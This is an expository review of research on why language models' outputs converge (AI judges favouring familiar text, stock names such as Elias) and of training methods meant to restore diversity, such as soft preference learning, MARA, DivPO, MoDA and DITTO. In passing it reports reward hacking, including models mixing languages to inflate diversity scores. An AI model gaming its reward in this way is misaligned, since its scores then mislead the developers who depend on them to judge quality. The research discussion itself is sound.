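In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four model families judge one another's answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more than the other judges did. These answers were also much more predictable to them, with each token getting about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that predictability causes the effect, since answers from the same family share other features.

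Some apparent favouritism is poor judgment. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one. When they replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model, the judge often voted for that too. On average, such errors accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

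*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a strong bias in AI judges. The researchers followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training and tested each version as both a writer and a judge of short stories. The trained versions' stories were more predictable to a base model from the other family, by 7 to 9 percent per token for OLMo-2 and about 24 percent for Zephyr.

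Training hardly changed how the models judged stories. With length held fixed, the OLMo-2 base model favoured the more predictable of two stories by about 2 percentage points on an average pair, and training did not measurably increase this. The Zephyr versions favoured the less predictable story slightly, if at all. The study used only ten story prompts, so it could have missed an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair.

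Human readers and AI judges can also disagree about whole stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an AI judge rated stories without knowing who had written them. The people found little difference in quality between human and AI stories, while the AI judge strongly favoured the AI ones. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore make the reward favour machine-like prose more than people do.

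Reward models seem to have preferences of their own, partly inherited from the language models that developers build them from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested how sensitive five reward models were to the styles of ten language models. They measured how much more probable a text was under one model than under the others. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular styles, but some were negative, so a reward model may penalise a style as well as favour it. Because the measure subtracts whatever is typical under all the models, the result is little evidence for or against a general preference for familiar text.

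### Elias and the lighthouse

Stock characters in AI stories can help trace a habit back to training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories, and half of the stories had a lighthouse.

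The models shared this stock but differed in what they used most. Gemini most often used "Elias", GPT "Mara" and Olmo 3 "Elara", while Claude titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in published novels and in the training data of Olmo 3. The table shows uses per million words.

| Word | AI stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
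|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, which suggests that post-training is a source. But only about 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words, far too few for imitation alone to explain the output.

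Typicality bias doesn't obviously explain these names either, because neither is typical of human fiction. It might still apply if the base model, when asked for a story, already slightly favours Elias over thousands of other names. A name can be rare overall and still be the most likely choice when the model starts a story. Hamilton and Mimno didn't test this, because they only compared word counts in collections of text.

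The share of stories with one of the eleven words rises from 3.0 percent in the SFT data to 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the data for the final reinforcement learning stage. Raters or AI judges may have liked such stories, but the rise doesn't establish this because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the preference data don't reward mentioning them.

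Another possible explanation is that training steers the model away from fan fiction and adult material, which make up many of the post-training stories. Gentle tales about clockmakers and lighthouse keepers would then earn a higher reward because they are safe. In the formula, that would be a difference in the "true" reward, and it would not depend on raters preferring familiar text.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes the tracing as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. That overstates the evidence, since Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether the name Elias disappeared.

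Experiments by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, with 20 models and 44,782 stories, suggest that the models' tendency to settle on a few names matters more than which names they choose. When the researchers banned the known favourites, the models started repeating other names, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A sharpened distribution would behave similarly, because removing its most likely name leaves the next most likely one with a large lead over the rest.

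## Training objectives that keep several good answers

Banning the names a model uses most leaves its output distribution as sharp as before. Several groups of researchers have tried to make it less sharp by changing the training objective so that good but less common answers keep a meaningful share of the output.

### Changing the penalty

β, the weight on the KL penalty, is the easiest setting to change, but a large β keeps the reference model's bad answers along with its variety, and a small β makes the model strongly favor one answer over another because of a tiny difference in reward. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reasoning training, reviews attempts to remove the KL penalty, relax it on a schedule or replace it with another divergence. These changes can help a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts at each. But they often make training unstable, which leads to reward hacking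 (high scores from exploiting flaws in the reward) or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

Slocum and colleagues take the penalty apart instead. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}_x(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the tuned model's answers, so it is high when the model writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and it is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues' method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy its own weight α:

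$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ideal model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

With two answers, this raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\beta$. It raises the reference model's odds to the power β/α. At α = 1, the ideal model therefore matches the raters' split, apart from the reference model's influence, which is mild when β is small. The table shows how often the ideal model gives the majority's answer at β = 0.1.

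| α | α/β | 60% prefer it, reference model gives both equally | 80% prefer it, reference model gives it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard RLHF) | 1 | 98% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 73% | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 72% |

No setting of β in standard RLHF could do this for both columns.

There is a DPO version as well, which needs no reward model. It changes one coefficient in the loss:

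$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The ideal model under soft preference learning is the ideal DPO model with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. This is the temperature formula with $T = \alpha/\beta$, applied to whole texts instead of tokens. With ordinary temperature, the model can sample nonsense at every token. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being a stray one, about 10 percent of hundred-token texts contain a stray token. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1 percent, about 63 percent do, and the model then has to continue from the stray token. A temperature on whole texts never changes which of two texts is more likely, so the best answer stays the most likely one.

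Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF with both DPO and soft preference learning, then asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both DPO stories they print are about Dr. Amelia and her father. With ordinary temperature set to 1.4, one story is about Dr. Amari and a sister, and the other starts with Dr. Amelia again but turns into fragments of code. With soft preference learning at α/β = 2, Dr. Alanna tells her mother about a cancer diagnosis, and Dr. Emma Hughes sits with an unconscious sister. The names and relatives vary, but the plot hardly changes, since in all six stories the doctor is a woman and the relative is ill or frail.

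Another comparison paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings. In six of them, it also beat every sampling method tested, including min-p, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one.

The drawback is clear in mathematics. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model and let it attempt school problems from GSM8K up to 128 times. With α/β at only 1.1, soft preference learning solved 24 percent of easy problems at the first attempt, against 34 percent for DPO. On hard problems the two were about equal at the first attempt, but after 128 attempts soft preference learning had solved 58 percent and DPO 49 percent. Raising DPO's ordinary temperature to 1.1 increased its result to 54 percent, so more than half of the gain was available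 without retraining. When both methods used min-p, DPO did better on the hard problems.

In theory, setting α = 1 represents preferences in proportion to how many people hold them, but Slocum and colleagues found that the method works best somewhere between that setting and standard DPO. For the doctor stories they used α = 0.2, which would still turn a 60/40 split into 88/12.

One reason may be that the two-answer formula leaves out all the other possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Suppose the DPO model gives each one a probability of $10^{-180}$, so users would never see one. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the whole-text temperature is 10, which raises each text's weight to $10^{-18}$. Their total weight is then $10^{76}$, against at most 1 for any single good answer. Taken literally, the formula's ideal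 model writes gibberish at these settings. The trained models didn't, even at α/β = 11, probably because the loss compares only pairs of real answers and never shifts probability towards other texts.

Preference matching, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, arrives at nearly the same place from the other direction. They ask which term $R(\pi(y \mid x))$, added to the reward, would make the ideal model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, so that $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$. At the maximum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every answer. Since $r$ must equal $\log \pi$ plus a constant, this gives a differential equation:

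$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + c$$

Its solution is $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that do not affect which model is best. The average of $-\log \pi$ over the model's answers is the entropy, so preference matching is soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0, with no reference model.

The gibberish problem is then at its worst, because only the reward keeps the model's text sensible. For real language, Xiao and colleagues had to use a variant that considers only responses resembling natural language. They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with it and measured the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, where zero would be a perfect match. The divergence fell by about a third, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. This measure treats the reward model's preferences as correct, including any bias toward longer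 or more familiar answers.

Xiao and colleagues considered the simpler option of stopping RLHF early, which they believe OpenAI has done. They argue that this can't fully remove the bias, because the training still optimizes the wrong objective.

### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and adjust the reward to compensate for it. In the ideal RLHF solution, two answers are equally likely when

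$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big)$$

An answer that the reference model rarely gives can therefore catch up if its reward is higher by exactly the right amount. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), supplies that amount. It takes every answer whose reward is above a threshold τ, picks as its anchor $z$ the one that the reference model finds most likely, and replaces the rewards of the good answers with

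$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Substituting $\bar r$ into the ideal solution cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so every good answer gets the same probability.

The reference model tells the two good jokes from earlier 30 percent and 2 percent of the time. If both get a reward of 1, standard RLHF keeps the first joke 15 times as likely as the second. MARA raises the rare joke's reward by $\beta \log 15$, which is 0.27 at β = 0.1, and the ideal model then tells each joke half the time. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0027 is enough.

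Training uses only a sample of the possible answers, so the method picks its anchor from the current batch. If the scale of the reward is unknown, the threshold can be an upper percentile of the batch's rewards. The change takes a couple of lines of code and needs no separate measure of variety.

MARA worked well on the task of giving either 1 or 2 at random. Many runs ended near an even split and still followed the required format, whereas ordinary training had almost always led the model to give just one of the numbers.

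The results on real requests are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on open-ended ones. A reward model not used in training rated answers from two versions of MARA higher (1.45 and 1.60) than those from two standard algorithms (1.28 and 1.32). MARA also made the wording more varied, but semantic distance was 0.19 with or without it, below the 0.22 of the model before training. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 3.9 and 4.0 with the standard algorithms, and 4.1 and 4.6 with the two versions of MARA. Since the standard errors are about 0.25, only the second version looks like an improvement, and even that is uncertain.

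This is roughly what one would expect from the formula, because MARA evens out the probabilities of texts, not of ideas. If a river metaphor has a thousand acceptable phrasings and a rubber band metaphor has ten, an even spread over texts still gives the river metaphor 99 percent of the probability. The bonus also grows with every token to which the reference model assigns a low probability, so it increases with length as long as the answer stays above the threshold.

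Inverse probability scaling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, avoids the problem of paraphrase by working with outcomes. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward of each outcome by its current probability, which cancels the advantage that ordinary training gives to common outcomes. For two outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the training path becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

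If the two rewards are equal, the first term vanishes and the second lowers the probability of the more common outcome until both are equally likely. Training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so an outcome with half the reward of another appears half as often.

The algorithm estimates the probabilities by counting how often each outcome appears. Suppose that in sixteen attempts, a model tells a common good joke twelve times, a rare good joke twice and bad jokes twice. The common joke's share is 0.75, so each telling earns a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33. The rare joke's share is 0.125, so each telling earns 1/0.125, or 8. Each of the two jokes earns 16 in total. A floor on the estimated share stops a very rare outcome from earning an enormous reward.

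On puzzles with a known set of answers, this found far more of the answers than ordinary training did, as described earlier. On the causal puzzles, the gain depended a good deal on the settings. With groups of four attempts, the model found 18 percent of the valid answers, compared with 16 percent under ordinary training. With groups of sixteen and a floor of 0.2, it found 44 percent, but with groups of thirty-two and the same floor, it found only 26 percent.

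For essays and stories, a developer would first have to sort the texts by idea, and the result would depend on how they were sorted. Two long texts are almost never identical, so without sorting, each text in a group of sixteen would make up one sixteenth of the group, and the correction would multiply every reward by the same number. That would have no effect, because GRPO, the algorithm Sinha and colleagues modify, rescales rewards within each group. Even in the grid world, where outcomes are easy to tell apart, the model that Sinha and colleagues trained this way reached both destinations but used only a few of the paths to each, much as a writing model might know several jokes but have only one way of telling each.

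The method is also difficult to use with reward models, because it makes probabilities proportional to rewards and so needs rewards with a meaningful zero. A program that checks answers provides one, but Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero because only the differences between them matter. Scores of 1 and 2 represent the same preference as scores of 11 and 12, but the method would split the probability between the two answers 33/67 in the first case and 48/52 in the second.

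### Choosing which answers to compare

A developer can also change the result of DPO by changing the pairs it trains on. Developers usually sample several answers, score them with a reward model, and train on the best against the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DivPO, which puts answers with rewards near the top in one pool and those with rewards near the bottom in another. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the high-reward pool, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary one in the low-reward pool. The loss is standard DPO with β = 0.1.

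The parameter ρ sets the size of the two pools as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest reward. At ρ = 0 the method matches ordinary DPO, and at ρ = 50 percent every answer belongs to one of the two pools. The researchers tried three definitions of unusual: low probability under the model itself, words that are rare among the sampled answers, and an assessment by a larger language model.

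They first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, the model named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. GPT-4o did far worse, giving only 38 different occupations for 10,000 people. The table gives the number of different values as a share of all valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. In the online versions, the model generates new pairs as it trains.

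| Model | Different values | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 100% |
| DPO | 20% | 99% |
| DivPO (rare words) | 45% | 99% |
| Online DPO | 9% | 100% |
| Online DivPO (rare words) | 54% | 100% |

Here every valid answer had the same reward, so both pools contained all the valid answers, and training made Astrid less likely only because it was common. Online training has an advantage in this setup because it draws new pairs from the current model, so an answer that was rare at the start becomes the rejected one once it is common. If all the pairs come from the original model, that answer stays preferred however common it becomes. Lanchantin and colleagues got more variety with online training in this setup, although online DPO lost more variety than offline DPO.

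In the story task, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ = 30 percent, the DivPO model used 75 percent more distinct words than the DPO model, but its reward model score was 6 percent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and eleven of the answers included "witness". DivPO's sixteen answers contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

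Much of this gain disappeared in full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write a paragraph from the five words. At ρ = 30 percent, the stories had 6 percent more distinct words than those from Llama's own keywords, with nearly the same quality score. At ρ = 50 percent, they had 20 percent more, and the score dropped by 5 percent. The measure also counts only words, so a story that replaces "witness" with "omniscient" counts as more varied even if the same things happen in it.

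Chung and colleagues' *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025) keeps all the preference pairs but weights them unequally. Song's survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as reweighting the objective to favour unique answers. A pair's weight rises with the deviation of its preferred answer, meaning how far that answer differs from the others to the same prompt.

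Weighting can change which answer the model favours without making it give a mix of answers. Suppose raters prefer a common joke to a rare one by 60 to 40, and every choice of the rare joke counts double. The training data then favour the rare joke by 80 to 60, and at β = 0.1 the ideal model tells it about 18 times as often as the common one. A weight of 1.5 would give a tie. Real pairs are more varied, and the effects may balance out over many prompts, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

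Creative preference optimization (CrPO), from Ismayilzada and colleagues (2025), rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, according to Song. These rewards don't guarantee variety, because a model could learn one very surprising coffee joke and tell it every time, unless the measure of novelty compares each answer with the model's other answers.

### Paying the model to differ

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by a score for how much it differs from the others. If two answers are equally good, the less common one therefore gets a higher reward, until they are about equally frequent.

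Multiplying quality by difference gives a worthless answer a score of zero, however strange it is. But a mediocre answer can still score higher than a good one if it is different enough. A good but familiar joke with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 scores 0.18, while a weak, odd joke with a quality of 0.4 and a difference of 0.8 scores 0.32.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares these methods directly and introduces its own, MoDA. MoDA prompts the model with one of six roles, named "role 1" to "role 6", and collects one answer from each. An answer earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold. Distance to the nearest answer is a stricter test than average distance, because a single outlier can raise the average for the whole group. If the prompt names no role, the model answers normally, which suits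 questions with one right answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each method, with its written reasoning switched off.

| Training | Vendi score on open-ended requests | GSM8K | Average of seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 84.5% | 62.9% |
| DARLING, on the same prompts as MoDA | 2.3 | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| DARLING, on its own recipe's prompts | 2.2 | 77.9% | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 2.9 | 80.5% | 66.2% |
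| MoDA | 4.4 | 86.7% | 73.2% |

Training with DARLING or DivPO made the model somewhat worse at mathematics. The average scores are harder to interpret because all four trained versions did far better than the original model on TruthfulQA. The original scored only 22 percent on that test with reasoning off but 65 percent with reasoning on, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the form the test requires.

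MoDA's lead also calls for some caution, because its developers ran the comparison and its training rewards embedding distance, which is close to what the variety scores measure. Asked for a shade of blue a hundred times, the MoDA model named 40 shades and the original about 18, which is a clear gain. Another example is less convincing. Asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles named that and *The Great Gatsby*, but also *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These answers are more varied, but fewer of them fit the question, and the last four titles seem to follow the same pattern.

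### What counts as different

A model can exploit any measure of difference included in its reward. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, models sometimes raised their variety by mixing languages when the reward didn't penalise this. The full reward penalises language mixing, excess length and broken formatting. A version trained only for difference had the highest variety, but its accuracy collapsed when the prompt named a role. Adding quality and difference together with fixed weights didn't solve this. A weight of 1 on difference gave a modest gain, and weights of 10 and 100 reduced accuracy.

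DARLING's results probably include a case of the same thing. On a task that asks for the title and abstract of a future scientific paper, the version trained on MoDA's prompts raised semantic distance from 0.16 to 0.54, but its quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. The added distance seems to come more from bad abstracts than from a wider range of good ideas.

MoDA can also lower the quality of answers as it makes them more varied. On NoveltyBench, a test of answer diversity, quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4 as semantic distance rose to 0.80. With reasoning switched on, distance on open-ended requests reached 0.91. If distance is one minus similarity, answers to the same request had an average similarity of about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests, though with a different embedding model. For the requests where distance reached 0.91, the MoDA paper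 reports accuracy on general ability tests instead of a quality score, so it doesn't show how good those answers were.

Slocum and colleagues found that measures of diversity can disagree once text breaks down. As they raised the temperature, embedding distance kept rising, but an AI judge's ratings of content variety began to fall at the highest settings.

| Method | Two answers differ if | Largest model trained |
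|---|---|---|
| Soft preference learning | their texts differ at all | 7 billion parameters |
| Preference matching | their texts differ at all | 7 billion |
| MARA | their texts differ at all | 3 billion |
| Inverse probability scaling | a program can tell the outcomes apart | 4 billion |
| DivPO | one is less probable, has rarer words or strikes a judge as unusual | 8 billion |
| MoDA | their embeddings are far apart | 9 billion |

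The methods at the top of the table are harder to game because they don't score difference, but the extra variety they produce may be only in wording. Those at the bottom come closer to producing what a reader would call a different answer, but they depend on how accurate their measure of difference remains during training. None of the methods measures viewpoint directly. Slocum and colleagues checked it afterwards and found that α/β = 2 widened the spread of positions on political statements about as much as an ordinary sampling temperature of 1.4, with more coherent answers.

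All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones. A larger model may have more good answers to recover, or it may be better at finding the flaws in a diversity score. Researchers at Meta developed DivPO, and three of them also worked on DARLING, so at least one large company has studied the problem. But the DivPO paper reports experiments on a copy of Llama, not a change to a released model.

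The quality scores come from reward models, AI judges and benchmark programs. A bias toward familiar text may have narrowed the range of the models' answers. If the scorers have the same bias, they will undervalue some unusual answers that human readers would like, and a threshold based on their scores will exclude those answers.

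## Training on demonstrations of how people write

The training objectives described so far change how often a model gives answers it can already produce, and most rely on a scorer that may also favor conventional writing. A developer can instead train the model on demonstrations, which are texts that a person wrote or edited to show the wanted output. Demonstrations can contain things the model would almost never produce by itself.

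Suppose someone wants an email inviting lab mates out for ice cream, and a chat model offers two polite, bland drafts. Choosing the better one doesn't reveal what the person would have written, but a demonstration does, because the person writes the email themselves. A researcher's demonstration for this task ends with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone".

A vote between two drafts has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit of information. The number of bits a text supplies is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability under the model. If an email has a hundred tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in eight, the whole email has a probability of $2^{-300}$ and supplies 300 bits. Many of those bits concern the email's subject, ice cream, rather than its style, and writing an email takes longer than choosing one. But a written email can include phrases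 that never appear in the model's drafts, which people can't select by voting.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, compared demonstrations with preference votes. One of them wrote four demonstration emails and also voted on 500 pairs of emails by Mistral 7B, a small chat model. Training the model on all 500 votes with DPO left it well short of the level that their own method, DITTO, reached with the four demonstrations. The votes helped more when the pairs came from a version already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO. The evidence is thin because it comes from one person, who helped design the method, and from samples of twenty pairs.

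### How DITTO turns a few texts into many comparisons

DITTO starts from a chat model and fewer than ten demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues first run a short round of SFT on the demonstrations, stopping when the loss is still about 1 per token. At that point the model gives the person's actual next token a probability of roughly 37 percent, so it has picked up some of the style without memorising the texts. This version becomes the reference model for the later training steps.

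The model then writes ten answers to the prompt of each demonstration. With seven demonstrations that makes 70 answers, and DITTO treats every one of them as worse than what the person wrote. Nobody has to read or rate them. After ten steps of DPO on these comparisons the model has changed, so it writes 70 new answers, while the old ones stay in the pool. DITTO ranks all the texts by where they came from:

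$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0$$

Here $D_E$ is the set of the person's demonstrations, and $D_t$ is the set of answers the model wrote in round $t$. The demonstrations rank above all of the model's answers, and answers from later versions of the model rank above those from earlier ones.

In each training batch, 70 percent of the comparisons paired a demonstration with an answer from the current model, 20 percent paired a demonstration with an answer from an earlier version, and 10 percent paired answers from a later and an earlier version. In a batch of 24, that is about 17, 5 and 2 comparisons. The main experiments ran 40 steps of DPO with β = 0.05.

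SFT only raises the probability of the person's words. The comparisons also lower the probability of what the model would write instead, such as a stock greeting. Shaikh and colleagues keep answers from earlier versions of the model because training against only the latest version's answers leads to overfitting.

The ranking depends on two assumptions. The first is that the person's own texts suit that person better, on average, than anything a model writes, though this needn't hold for every pair. The second is that the model improves from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues observed this in most cases but can't guarantee it, and the results got worse after more than six rounds.

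They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method won 70.1 percent of its comparisons with other methods on a set of student texts. It won 68.1 percent without comparisons between versions of the model, and 63.6 percent without the older answers. When the model wrote all its answers at the start instead of writing new ones during training, it won 57.3 percent. The largest drop, to 45.8 percent, came from replacing the reference model with the latest version of the model after every round. This makes sense because the demonstration is always the preferred text in a comparison, so the loss always rewards a wider gap between it and the other answer. A fixed reference model and an early stop keep the model from drifting towards repeating the demonstrations.

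Shaikh and colleagues argue that such training can even produce a model that does better than the demonstrations. Write $J$ for the RLHF objective, $\pi^*$ for its ideal model and $\hat\pi$ for the trained one. The trained model's average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the model beats the demonstrations whenever this exceeds their average reward. The statement is correct but hard to use, because nobody knows the reward. It also matters little for style. If the aim is to sound like a particular person, the model can hardly do better than that person.

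### The benchmarks and the email study

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on 20 authors: ten students who had written emails and blog posts on controversial topics, and ten news writers. For each author, they trained a separate model on seven of that author's texts. They then gave GPT-4 a real text by the author and two generated ones, and had it choose the generated text that better matched the author. To check GPT-4's judgments, they gave it texts on the same topic by two different students, and it picked the right student's text 82 percent of the time.

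Sixteen people, many of them PhD students with experience of prompting, took part in the email study. Each participant chose four email tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. Most started from a GPT-4 draft and changed nearly half of it. The other two tasks served as the test. Participants made 320 choices between pairs of emails without knowing which method had produced them.

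The table shows how often each method won against the others.

| Method | Student texts (GPT-4 judging) | News (GPT-4 judging) | Emails (participants judging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, examples in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | – |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
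| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

DITTO beat SFT by an average of about 12 points on the two benchmarks and 13 in the email study. It also beat GPT-4, a much more capable model that had the same examples in its prompt, by about 18 points on the benchmarks and 17 in the email study. On the student texts alone, however, its lead over GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

The email study is the better evidence because the judges were the people whose style the models were supposed to match. But it is small, with only 32 emails per method. The prompts participants wrote themselves did slightly worse than showing GPT-4 the examples, which suggests that people find it easier to show their style than to describe it.

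Examples in a prompt can also produce a caricature. When asked for an email about a recipe, GPT-4 with casual examples in its prompt wrote in capitals about a "bomb-diggity recipe". The DITTO model wrote a relaxed note that left open whether the dish was lentil bolognese or "bolognesa".

The first few demonstrations helped DITTO most. Its win rate on the student texts was 5 percent higher with two demonstrations than with one, 11.9 percent higher with three, and 15.4 percent higher with seven. DITTO's advantage over prompting was also larger for authors whose demonstrations resembled one another.

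The trained models lost other abilities. In a test with one author, the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt fell from 31 to 13 percent, and some models replied that they had no idea how to write code. DITTO stores what it learns in a small set of added weights. Switching these off restored the original score, so a developer can do this for unrelated requests.

Starting from a base model, which lacks the assistant's voice, did not help. The base version of Mistral won only about one in ten comparisons against DITTO, whether it was prompted with the demonstrations or trained on them with SFT. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that a handful of texts can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

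### Examples in the prompt

Few people will train a model on their own emails. It is much easier to put some examples of their writing in the prompt, which is known as few-shot prompting. Two studies have tested how well this works for ordinary writers.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could imitate the writing of about 400 people. For each person, they gave the models five writing samples and a summary of what to write next, then checked the results with author-identification software. The models partly imitated news articles and emails, whose form is fairly fixed, but did poorly on blogs and forum posts. More examples helped little, and an AI detector still recognised the imitations easily. The models ran at temperature 0, which may have favoured a generic voice.

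*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) measured how far the imitations were from the writers' own work. It covered 50 bloggers from 1999 to 2004. Qwen 3 32B, an open model, wrote 1,000 posts from neutral summaries. Some prompts contained nothing about the blogger. Others added five of the blogger's posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or posts by other people as examples of what to avoid. The main measure was LUAR, an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together.

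| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Generated posts and the intended blogger's real posts | 0.484 to 0.508 |
| Generated posts imitating the same blogger | 0.932 |
| Generated posts imitating different bloggers | 0.858 |

When the model had no information about a blogger, its text scored 0.484 for similarity to that blogger's writing. Giving it five sample posts raised the score to 0.508, which closed about 9 percent of the gap to the similarity between a blogger's own posts. By this measure, the imitations resembled the bloggers' writing less than the posts of two random bloggers resembled each other.

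The prompts did have an effect. About 92 percent of the time, two posts imitating the same blogger were more alike than two imitating different bloggers. But the model was still writing in its own voice, with slight variations that a reader who saw only its output might mistake for 50 learned styles.

The results were more favorable when an AI judge scored the posts. It looked for traits it had extracted from each blogger's posts, and found 54 percent of them in posts written from a style profile but only 43 percent in the bloggers' real posts. Sawant attributes this to circularity, because the profile and the judge's checklist came from the same kind of summary. A written profile records the traits a language model identifies, which may not be the ones that make a style distinctive.

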